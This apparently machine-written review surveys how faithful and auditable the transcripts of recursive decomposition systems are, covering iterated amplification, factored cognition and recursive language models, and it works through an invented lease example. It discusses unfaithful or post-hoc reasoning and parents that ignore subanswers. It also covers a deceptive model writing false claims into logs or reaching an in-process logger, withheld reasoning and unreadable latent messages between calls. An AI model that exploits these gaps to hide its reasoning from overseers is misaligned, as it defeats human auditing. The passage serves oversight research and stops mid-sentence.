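# Faithfulness and auditability of transcripts from recursive decomposition systems

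## Recursive decomposition and the transcripts it leaves

Recursive decomposition answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones. Each smaller question goes to a separate run of a language model or to a separate person, and either may split it again, so the questions form a tree. Answers return up the tree, and the run at the top uses them to write a reply. The system stores a transcript of every question and answer in the tree, along with any reasoning the models or people wrote down.

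AI safety researchers took up recursive decomposition because its transcripts seem to show the system's reasoning in a form people can inspect. But the stored text may not reflect the computation that produced the final answer, and the tree of subproblems may be far too large for anyone to read.

### Calls, contexts and chains of thought

A language model is a program that continues a text, one word or part of a word at a time. A call is one run of the model, from question to answer. The context of a call is all the text available to the model during that run, including instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. A plain model keeps no memory between calls, so if a later call needs something that an earlier one worked out, a person or a program has to copy it into the new context.

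Models often do better, especially in mathematics, when they write out their reasoning before they answer, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. People can also read this written reasoning, called the chain of thought. Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025) see this as a chance to monitor for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they describe such monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile.

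Decomposition spreads reasoning over several model calls, whereas a chain of thought is written in one. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three stages. Suppose the question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, an example from one of the paper's test sets. In the decomposition stage, the model lists subquestions, which here would be how many members each band had. It then answers each subquestion in a fresh context that does not contain the original question. In the recomposition stage, the model answers the original question after receiving it again with the subquestions and subanswers. The call that issues a subquestion is the parent call, the call that answers it is a subcall, and any text passed between them is a message.

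Working software now uses recursive decomposition. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into computer-checkable proofs. A coordinating agent assigns tasks to sub-agents, which have no access to the coordinator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files it attached. Recursive language models, which call themselves on pieces of a long text, are closely related.

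### Iterated amplification

The best-known safety proposal built on decomposition is iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set it out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and their starting point was a problem about training. To train a model, someone has to be able to tell good output from bad. For some tasks, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, no single person can do this reliably, and waiting a decade to see how the trains run is too slow. Their proposal was to let the person use the model as a team of assistants, and to train the model on what the team produces. One round goes as follows:

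1. A person, H, receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model, X, returns a subanswer A₁. H reads it and writes the next subquestion, and this repeats a fixed number of times, k.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
4. X trains on the result, learning to give A when it receives Q directly.

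The next round starts with the improved X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the person H working with copies of X. To save H's time, they also trained a second model on the stored transcripts to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This second model then generated most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for a person answering with access to a model M, and uses the term imitative amplification for repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

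At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into pieces that X now gets right. X learns these answers too, and the process repeats, with the answers X learns from staying slightly better than its own. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares this to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's first guesses, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have chosen.

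Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model receives a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item x ends up after k applications. For k = 5, a person can decompose the question by asking where x lands after two applications (y), where y lands after two more (z), and where σ sends z. The person never needs to see the whole of σ. Across the five tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to decompose, while direct training needed tens of millions of worked examples.

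These results show that the training loop is stable, but they don't test whether people can split up real problems, because a hand-written algorithm played the part of H throughout. The researchers stated this limitation. OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), likewise described the idea as "in its very early stages".

Suppose the rounds go on forever and the model imitates perfectly. The person then consults something that answers exactly as that person would if they could consult it too. This limit is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". No one can build HCH, but it defines the goal of amplification, which is the considered judgement of a person who can consult endless copies of themselves. A trained model only approximates those copies. It answers directly and need not follow the steps of the tree it learned from.

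### Factored cognition

HCH is worth approximating only if hard thinking can be broken into small pieces, a hypothesis called factored cognition. In 2018, Ought, a non-profit that studied this hypothesis, asked whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" could together answer difficult questions.

In a talk from the same year, Ought described the arrangement it had in mind, in which each person gets a workspace with one question and perhaps fifteen minutes. The person can reply, take notes on a scratchpad, or send subquestions to other people, with a budget to divide among them. A message can include a pointer to something too long to write out, such as a novel, and the recipient opens it when needed. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. According to Ought, short time limits and a different person in each workspace guarantee that no unobserved state builds up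 during the work. This guarantee applies only to what accumulates across the tree, not to what happens in one person's head during the fifteen minutes or inside a model during one call.

Some kinds of thinking look hard to factor. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook solves problems with intuitions built up over all the earlier exercises, and the speaker admitted having no clear idea how many workers with fifteen minutes each could replace those intuitions. By July 2018 Ought had run only informal experiments, with one user at a time doing the whole breakdown. Whether factored cognition works in general, and how much quality it loses, remains an empirical question.

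### An example: the tenant and the lease

In an invented example, a tenant wants to know whether they may leave in March without penalty. The lease, including its riders and attached letters, is 400 pages long. The root call, at the top of the tree, splits the question into three subquestions: which clauses govern leaving, what notice they require, and whether the tenant gave it. Each subquestion goes to its own call, which splits it into two more, each with its own call. This makes ten calls in all, including the root.

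| Call | Question it receives | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Root | May this tenant leave in March without penalty? | Yes, on 31 March 2027. |
| 1 | Which clauses govern leaving early? | Clause 14 and rider 3. |
| 1a | Which clauses on pages 1–200 deal with leaving early? | Clause 14, page 61: the tenant may leave early without charge after giving written notice. |
| 1b | Which clauses on pages 201–400 deal with leaving early? | Rider 3, page 312: it changes the notice period in clause 14. |
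| 2 | What notice do clause 14 and rider 3 require for leaving in March? | Ninety days, in writing. |
| 2a | What notice period does clause 14 set? | Sixty days. |
| 2b | How does rider 3 change that period? | It adds thirty days for departures from January to March. |
| 3 | Did the tenant give ninety days' written notice? | Yes, 119 days. |
| 3a | On what date did the tenant give notice? | 2 December 2026. |
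| 3b | Was the notice in writing, and what leaving date does it name? | Yes, a letter; 31 March 2027. |

The order matters because the question in call 2 is about clause 14 and rider 3, which call 1 has to find first. The full transcript also includes the chain of thought from each call. In call 3a, it might read: "The letter on page 396 has the date 2/12 and no year. Other dates in the lease put the day first, and the landlord's reply mentions December. So the tenant gave notice on 2 December."

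### Why the safety case leans on the transcript

Ordinary training evaluates a model by its results. In a later essay, Ought contrasted this with supervising the process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly, although nobody had ever seen such a telescope do so, because they understood its modules and the plan that joined them. A decomposition system might be trusted for the same reason. If every step is small and acceptable, and the steps are the whole computation, then a bad answer can only come from a step that some reviewer could have rejected. Ought expressed a similar hope but said it fell far short of a guarantee.

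It falls short partly because acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable whole. Someone who follows simple rules for passing slips of paper can carry out a computer program without understanding it, and that person's good sense then has no influence on what the program does. The objection applies here because decomposition is general enough to run any algorithm. The Ought talk emphasizes this generality and describes workspaces where the user applies a function to a list "without the user knowing or caring" what either contains. Defenders of amplification reply that harm must come from somewhere, so if no part pursues a bad end and the way of combining the parts does not introduce one, the whole should stay safe. The dispute again depends on factored cognition, specifically on whether the pieces of a hard problem still mean something to the people who handle them.

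Even with that question set aside, the argument asks a good deal of the transcript.

The transcript must be complete, with every call, every message, and everything else that shaped an answer. If the system ran call 3a four times and stored only the last attempt, a reviewer would see one date and miss the three conflicting dates from earlier attempts.

A transcript has to be faithful, meaning that the recorded steps are the ones that determined the answer. A complete record may contain every word the system produced and still give a false picture of why the root answered yes.

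People also have to be able to check the transcript within their review budget, the number of calls they have time to examine. At five minutes per call, a reviewer can check ten calls in fifty minutes. If each call produces three subquestions, down to ten levels below the root, the tree contains 88,573 calls, and checking them all at the same pace would take one reviewer more than three years of full-time work.

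Checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps, which *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) calls "supervision", helps at modest scale. The paper describes developers who built systems for answering questions about scientific papers. They began with a trivial decomposition, compared its output with known good answers, used a viewer to trace each failure to a particular subtask, and repaired that subtask. They knew when to look for a failure because they had the right answers, but a reviewer usually has only the decomposition tree when the question is too hard for humans to answer.

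### What faithfulness means

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". For a tree of calls, faithfulness is the degree to which the transcript reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies. A critic can always find some input on which an explanation departs from the model's real reasoning, so every explanation would fail a yes-or-no standard. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given kind of task.

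A transcript can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Suppose call 3a had read 2/12 as 12 February, recorded that reading, and returned it. Call 3 would have counted forty-seven days, and the root's answer to the tenant would have been no. Because the transcript faithfully records the misreading, a reader could find the mistake and correct it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, likewise instructs judges to count a "flawed but genuine" line of reasoning as faithful.

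A transcript can be readable without showing which steps affected the answer. Du and colleagues give an example from a model's chain of thought on a competition geometry problem. In one step the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and in a later one that the error may lie in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences are clear, and they look equally important. The researchers restarted the model many times from before and after each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first step made no difference, while the second raised the proportion from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

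A reviewer who finds a transcript convincing has therefore measured what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting that a design is "inherently interpretable" just because its developers say it is. That assumption is easy to make about decomposition systems because their steps are visible.

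Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the idea precise enough to test. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. They ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. (This is narrower than a complete record of the tree.)
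- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A text can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a polished justification written after the model had settled on its answer is sufficient but may be unnecessary. Jia and colleagues point out that reading the text can't establish necessity, which takes an experiment that alters the reasoning to see what happens. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from small synthetic tasks, where a consistent chain of steps may be real step-by-step work or an explanation made up afterwards.

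### Between calls and within a call

In a tree of calls, a transcript can be unfaithful between calls or within a call. Between-call faithfulness holds when a parent's answer depends on the messages it received in the way those messages suggest. Within-call faithfulness holds when the reasoning written inside a call is the reasoning that produced its answer.

Research on single chains of thought had already found both kinds of failure. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call reasoning ignored when a model gives the same answer even after someone cuts or corrupts the reasoning, and biased when the answer depends on something the reasoning never mentions, such as a user's hint. They expected separate contexts to reduce bias, because a subcall cannot follow a hint that its subquestion does not contain. But the recomposing call does see the original question, including any hint, and they noted that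 it may still ignore subanswers that conflict with the answer it favors. *SwarmBench* (2026) lists "waiting but ignoring the returned information" among the common failures of agents that coordinate other agents.

In the lease example, suppose the root receives all three subanswers and then writes, "Leases like this nearly always let a tenant go after proper notice. Yes." If this accurately describes how the model decided, the reasoning inside the root is faithful, as is the reasoning in the nine calls below it, and only between-call faithfulness fails. The root would have answered yes even if call 3 had reported that the tenant never gave notice. Anyone who reads only the questions and answers in the table will wrongly think the conclusion was based on the subanswers. A reviewer who opens the root call can detect this failure because the model wrote down how it decided.

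The opposite case is harder to catch. Call 2a writes that it has found clause 14 on page 61, quotes it, and returns sixty days. But the model would have returned sixty days whatever the clause contained, because sixty is a common figure in the leases it trained on. The later calls do use this figure. Call 2 adds the thirty days from the rider, call 3 counts against ninety, and the root relies on call 3, so changing the sixty to forty-five would change the later figures too. The answer is right for this lease, but if clause 14 had set ninety days, the tenant would have had to give 120 days' notice, and a letter sent 119 days ahead would have been one day late.

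## What the log records and what it leaves out

A transcript contains whatever the software around the models writes to disk, which varies between systems. The recursive language model, or RLM, is a useful case because its developers have published the code, the log format and several annotated runs. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced it as a way to answer questions about inputs far too long for a model's context.

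### How a recursive language model works

Most systems put the whole input into the model's context. An RLM starts a Python session and stores the input there as a variable, a named value that code can read and change. The root call receives only the length of the input, a short excerpt, and instructions for reaching the rest. The run then follows a loop:

1. The root writes Python code, which can search the input, cut slices from it, and send any slice to a subcall with a question.
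2. The software runs the code and puts the subanswers into variables in the session.
3. The root sees whatever the code printed, up to a fixed length. The RLMs in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) have a limit of 20,000 characters for each block of code.
4. The root writes more code, or ends the run by giving an answer, either in its own words or by naming a variable that holds one.

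Because code makes the subcalls, a loop a few lines long can launch thousands of them. On one test of questions about pairs of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly and 58 when it was the root of an RLM, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions.

The limit on printed output keeps the root's context from filling up, and Zhang and colleagues consider it essential to the design. It also lets a subanswer pass from a variable into a calculation, and from there into the final answer, without the root reading it.

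### A published run

Zhang and colleagues describe one run that used Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model. The input was a list of 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user ID. Each question belonged to one of six categories, such as "location" and "abbreviation", but the list did not show which. The task was to list every pair of users who each had at least one question in the category "abbreviation" or "description and abstract concept".

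The root began by printing the first few hundred characters and the first ten lines. It then wrote a function that sent up to a hundred lines at a time to a subcall, with a prompt to categorize each question. Eight subcalls covered the list. The root's code joined the eight subanswers in one variable and printed the first twenty lines, so the root received only a small sample of the labels. More code grouped the labels by user, found 131 qualifying users, and stored all 8,515 possible pairs of them (131 × 130 / 2) in another variable.

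The root only had to return that variable, but its attempt failed. It checked the list, restarted the classification with new subcalls, and repeated this several times. When the software prompted it for an answer, the root wrote out its own, which was wrong, instead of returning the list its code had built from the subanswers.

The full log shows that the final answer did not come from the subanswers, because it contains the code and the form in which the root gave its answer. Someone who read only the subquestions, the subanswers and the final answer could easily assume that it did. An auditor who has the input can also rerun the code on the stored subanswers, rebuild the list of pairs, and compare it with what the root returned.

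### Software records and model reports

According to the documentation for RLM, the software that Zhang and colleagues released, the log for each round of the loop contains the prompt, the root's response, the code, anything the code printed, and any errors. For each subcall, it contains the prompt, the response and the name of the model. The log also includes token counts (a token is a word or part of a word) and running times.

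Ordinary software writes all these entries, but models wrote some of the text inside them. An entry that contains a subanswer therefore supports two separate claims. The software establishes that the subcall returned this text, while the truth of the text depends on the model. The lease example has both kinds of claim in nearly every call:

| Call | What the software can establish | What a model reports |
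|---|---|---|
| 1a | Pages 1–200 entered the context, and the reply named clause 14. | The call read all 200 pages, and no other clause on them deals with leaving early. |
| 3 | The call received the dates 2 December 2026 and 31 March 2027, and returned 119 days. | The call counted the days between the two dates. |
| 3a | Page 396 entered the context, and the reply was 2 December 2026. | Other dates in the lease put the day first. |

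The software's entries can contradict the model's. If call 3a received only page 396, it could not have compared the letter with other dates in the lease, even if its chain of thought describes doing so. If call 3 subtracted the dates in code, the log holds the code and its result, so readers can check the count themselves.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, makes a similar distinction for the links between steps. A link is instrumented if the software running the agent emits it, declared if the agent reports it, as when a model cites a page as its source, and inferred if it comes from someone's later judgement. Declared links are the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. The survey treats written reasoning the same way, as something the model produced and not an observation of the computation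 behind the answer. Any claim that one step depended on another is inferred unless the software itself triggers the second step. A log can show that a subcall sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

A program sends text to the model, receives text back, and copies both into the log. Because the model does not write these entries, their accuracy does not depend on its intentions. A deceptive model can put a false statement in its reply, and the log will contain an accurate copy of it. To falsify the entry itself, the model would need some way to change the program or the log file.

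*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) applies this idea to agents that keep notes on their own work. It assumes that an attacker can write to the notes. When a note contains a claim that a required safety check took place, a separate program accepts the claim only if it finds the check in a protected record of the actions that really ran.

The argument fails if code written by the model can access the logger. According to the RLM repository, the default setting runs the model's code in the same process as the RLM itself, with minimal security, and the developers advise against using it in production. They also support sandboxes on separate machines, where the code has to request every subcall from the host, so the host can record each one where the model can't access it. Logging is optional, and a run without a logger leaves no trajectory to examine.

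Even a perfect record of inputs doesn't contain everything that influenced a call. In another published run, GPT-5 had to search a thousand documents for the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The log records that the root's first block of code searched for "dinengdeng", "Agoo" and "La Union", none of which appear in the question. The run found the right winner, and Zhang and colleagues attribute these terms to the model's prior knowledge. No log of a run can show which training documents they came from.

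### Withheld reasoning

A company that serves a model may withhold the model's chain of thought or return only a summary. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, for example, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model. The RLM log has no separate field for a subcall's reasoning, so the transcript may contain only one line from a subcall that generated pages of reasoning.

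In the lease example, the chain of thought from call 3a shows how the model resolved an ambiguous date. If the provider returns only "2 December 2026", an auditor cannot tell that the date was ambiguous. A summary such as "found the date of notice in the letter" would be true but would still omit the ambiguity. Without the original chain of thought, the auditor cannot check the summary or test whether the reasoning was necessary.

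If the provider includes hidden reasoning in its token counts, a reader who sees a large count beside a short reply can at least tell that the model wrote more than the log contains.

The auditor also relies on the provider to identify which model replied. The log stores the model name the software requested, but a provider can update a model without changing its name. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI systems in use, lists false claims about a model's identity among the ways a company could undermine oversight.

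### Shared memory and caches

Ought's guarantee that no unobserved state builds up across the tree holds only if each call starts fresh. Software can break this condition for good practical reasons. For example, the RLM repository offers persistent sessions, which keep variables and history from one question to the next, and optional compaction, which automatically summarizes the history as it grows.

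Suppose the same session had answered a question about another tenant's lease the day before, and a variable named `notice_period` still held that lease's value of sixty days. Code in call 2 could use that value without anyone opening clause 14. The log would show the code reading `notice_period`, but an auditor with only today's log could not tell which lease the number came from. Compaction may also leave the auditor with a conclusion that rests on a detail the summary dropped.

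*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record for every transfer of information, including each compaction. A compaction's record would list the identifiers and fixed constraints that the summary kept or dropped, and point to the full text.

As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache, which the server may reuse when a later call begins with the same text. Correct reuse should not change the answer, but the customer usually cannot check this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends flagging any record for which the server does not reveal the state of its cache.

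### Random sampling and replay

Running call 3a again with exactly the same text cannot establish whether the model gave the recorded answer at the time. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the second run may return 12 February even if the log is accurate. A matching answer would be weak evidence that the log is accurate, because a forger could have recorded an answer that the model often gives. Many runs would show how often today's model gives each date, but the provider may have changed the model since the log was recorded.

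*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) distinguishes two procedures called replay. In the first, an engineer gives the recorded inputs to a live model, whose outputs may differ from the originals. In the second, the software reconstructs the recorded run from stored material. One version, mocked replay, supplies the stored response wherever the original run called a model. In a test of ten scenarios, NovaFabric made no live model calls during mocked replay. However, only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to completion, because the software did not yet supply stored responses in place of the tools.

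Mocked replay suits an RLM well because much of its work happens in code. In the run with 8,515 pairs, replay would confirm that the eight subanswers lead to exactly that list of pairs, but it can't confirm that the subanswers were right or that the model would give them again.

### Calls that exchange activations

The gaps described so far are all text or stored values missing from the log. Some experimental systems don't use text to pass information between calls. Instead, one model directly passes another its activations, the long lists of numbers it turns text into during processing. This method is called latent communication.

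The simplest version uses the KV cache. When one agent sends text to another, the receiver computes its own activations from the words alone. If both agents run the same model, the sender can send its cache instead. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to join the sender's cache to the receiver's instructions at each layer, so that the receiver continues as though it had processed the sender's context itself. This works because the model generates each new token from the cache and does not need the original words.

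Other methods pass different material. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes Interlat, which sends compressed activations from one agent to another, and LatentMAS, which gives several agents a shared working memory made of activations. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for a different model. In their early experiments, communicating through the adapter was 8.5 times faster than communicating through text.

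It isn't clear whether latent messages lead to better answers than text. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent gains in accuracy over text on mathematics, commonsense and coding tests. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which the latent channel matched text but never beat it, and an audit by Zhang and Emu which found that agents can appear to communicate while the channel carries little information. The same paper notes that deployed multi-agent systems still exchange text. The problem is therefore mostly limited to research systems for now, though developers have a reason to adopt latent messages because they are faster.

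If call 2a in the lease example passed its cache to call 2, there would be no subanswer reading "Sixty days". The log could store the cache, but an auditor would find only numbers and could not establish what information call 2a had passed to call 2. KVMARK adds a watermark designed to reveal changes to a cache in transit. The watermark can show that call 2 received exactly what call 2a sent, but it doesn't make the contents readable.

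*Draft-KV* (2026) goes further towards readability by reconstructing text from latent messages. It also examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message arrives. A reconstruction might help an auditor, but another learned system produces it, and it may miss something in the message that the receiver uses.

### Making a record complete and tamper-evident

Anyone who controls an ordinary database can change a log after the run. The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Even a small change to the text produces a different string. In a hash chain, the string for each entry also depends on the one before:

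hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th log entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the resulting string. If someone edits the fifth entry, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get strings that differ from the stored ones for that entry and every entry after it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of records on four levels, from lowest to highest: no protection, storage that allows only additions, hash chains, and digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Few systems reach the upper levels. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or signing in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed.

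Logging overhead can't be the main obstacle. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained action logs. With one event per call, the tree of 88,573 calls described earlier would need about four extra seconds and 45 megabytes, on top of the text itself.

A hash chain doesn't stop a person who holds the entire log from changing an entry and recomputing every hash after it, so *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes on a blockchain that the agents' operator does not control. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

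These methods protect entries that reached the log, but they cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logger for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call in its tests, but its average completeness was 0.652 when Seyedkazemi Ardebili counted every kind of evidence each scenario required.

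Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, no one can tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many entries there are. In the lease example, the rule might be that every date in an answer must come from a page the call received. If the log stores replies but not the pages sent to each call, this rule is undecidable for the whole tree.

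They also note that current traces rarely represent retries as distinct events. Call 3a, which ran four times but left only its last answer in the transcript, is an example. The advice service that runs the system could close this gap by putting the model's code in a sandbox and sending every request through a host that the code cannot alter. The host would number each request before forwarding it and log each reply before passing it on. At the end of the run, the service would deposit the final hash with an outside party.

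If the landlord later disputed the advice, an auditor could check the log against that hash. The log would contain all four attempts at call 3a, with the page each received and the date each returned. The auditor could see the code that kept the fourth date, and replay it on the stored replies to confirm that the other three dates did not affect the answer. If the provider had withheld the reasoning, the auditor still could not say why the fourth attempt read 2/12 as 2 December.

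## Whether a parent's answer depends on the answers it received

The log of the lease example shows that the root received "Yes, 119 days" from call 3 and then answered yes. Finding out whether it would have answered differently after "No, 47 days" takes an experiment.

### Why separate contexts should help

Suppose the tenant had added, "My brother is a solicitor and he's sure I can." A model that does all the work in one context has that sentence available at every step. It may read the ambiguous date 2/12 as 2 December because that lets the tenant leave, and never mention the brother. Call 3a receives only the relevant pages and the question of when the tenant gave notice, so the brother's opinion can't affect how it reads the date.

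The root can still pass the opinion on through the wording of a subquestion. For example, "Can you confirm that the tenant gave notice in good time?" suggests to the subcall that the answer should be yes. The choice of subquestions can also introduce bias. A root biased towards yes might leave out a subquestion about whether a rider changes the notice period, and its final answer could then be biased even if every subcall answered its own question correctly.

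Even with neutral subquestions, a gap remains at recomposition. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) distinguishes four ways in which a question, some written reasoning and an answer can be connected:

- Causal chain: the question leads to the reasoning, and the reasoning leads to the answer.
- Common cause: the model already leans towards an answer, and the reasoning is an explanation written to go with it.
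- Full connection: the answer depends on both the question and the reasoning.
- Isolation: the answer depends on the question alone.

Separate contexts make the common-cause pattern less likely, because a subcall can't write a justification for the root's preferred answer without information about what that answer is. They don't prevent isolation, because the root still has the original question when it recomposes and can answer it without using the subcalls' answers.

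### The 2023 experiment

The main evidence that separate contexts help comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They tested one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA need several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

The model answered in three ways. With chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in one context. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them, still in one context. With factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, then recomposed the answers into a final one. Comparing the three helps separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of separate contexts.

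| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher means the answer needs more of the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
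| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

For the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each step, starting with no reasoning, and recorded how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning. If the model settles on its answer early, the later steps may have no effect on it. The score is the area between the curve of these match rates and the 100 per cent line, so it grows when the model needs more of the reasoning.

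For the planted-mistake test, the same model was used in a separate context to rewrite one step to contain an error. It then regenerated all later steps, and the researchers asked the original question again with the altered reasoning in place. They did this for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning.

Factored decomposition did best on both tests, but the gains seem to have different causes. The question-and-answer format alone raised the share of changed answers from 9.6 to 28.7 per cent, and separate contexts added only a further 4.9 points. On the truncation test, the format made almost no difference, but separate contexts nearly doubled the score.

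The other two tests introduced a bias that the model was unlikely to mention. In the first, the user named a wrong answer as probably correct. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points when the model answered with no reasoning, and by more with chain-of-thought decomposition. It fell least with factored decomposition, but still by 9.2 points. The model had the suggestion in its context both when it wrote the subquestions and when it recomposed, and the experiment doesn't separate the suggestion's effects at these two steps.

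In the second bias test, the correct choice in every worked example in the prompt was A. The researchers measured accuracy only on questions whose correct answer was not A. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points when the model answered without reasoning, but hardly changed under any of the three reasoning methods. They attributed the small gain for factored decomposition to noise, so this test gives no reason to prefer any of the three over the others.

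The researchers also tested for a less direct form of flattery, using prompts in which users described their own views before asking a related question. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree with them about half the time. Factored decomposition disagreed in 14.7 per cent of cases, compared with 4.7 for chain of thought and 5.2 for chain-of-thought decomposition. The researchers doubted that this was another success, because the model had often failed to write subquestions that conveyed who the user was, so it lacked the information it needed to flatter them.

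Separate contexts remove useful information in the same way. The researchers saw subquestions that were unanswerable without more context, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. This may explain part of the loss in accuracy, which left factored decomposition only 2.1 points ahead of answering directly from worked examples.

### What a changed answer shows

Under factored decomposition, about two-thirds of answers stayed the same after a planted mistake. Some of the mistakes were harmless, but the researchers judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for factored decomposition, the model changed its answer for at most about half of the mistakes that should have changed it.

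When an answer does change, the text must have influenced it. But a parent that believes whatever it receives will also change its answer, so it will score very well on this test. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents believe false information they receive. They asked 14 models to summarize documents using a sub-agent, which returned a five-sentence summary of each document without the source text. They replaced one headline claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the summary of a famous paper on attention in neural networks said that its model used convolution instead.

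The false claim reached the agent's final answer in 40.1 per cent of cases, and in 26.8 per cent on items the agent had answered correctly without the sub-agent. When agents answered questions about long documents, the rates were 94.7 and 91.9 per cent. These parents depended heavily on their subanswers, so the subanswers are a better guide to where an answer came from, but the answer's accuracy also depends on the subcall that supplied it.

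A parent that rejects a false subanswer may be just as faithful if it records why. If the root in the lease example received "No, 47 days" and wrote that this conflicted with the letter's date, its unchanged "yes" would count in favor of its faithfulness.

A changed answer also doesn't show how the model used the text. Suppose the root answers yes if its last subanswer begins with "Yes" and no otherwise. If an auditor changes "Yes, 119 days" to "No, 47 days", the root's answer changes as a reader would expect, even though the number of days had no effect.

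An unrelated message can have a similar effect. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested agents that exchange activations instead of text. As a control, they replaced the sender's message with one it had produced for a different problem from the same test. On one set of mathematics problems, messages about the right problem raised a small model's accuracy by 15.00 percentage points, and messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33. The receiver therefore did better partly because it received any message at all, regardless of content. The same control can be used when agents exchange text.

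Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check their scores against the model's true reasoning, because they had no access to it. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) note more generally that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Each test rules out one way of being unfaithful.

### An intervention test for any parent

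An auditor can apply the same idea to a single parent in a tree. The parent receives a question q and subanswers a₁, …, aₙ. The auditor replaces one subanswer, aᵢ, with a different text, aᵢ′, and leaves the rest of the context alone. The parent then runs many times with the original subanswer and many times with the replacement. For any answer y, the effect of the replacement is

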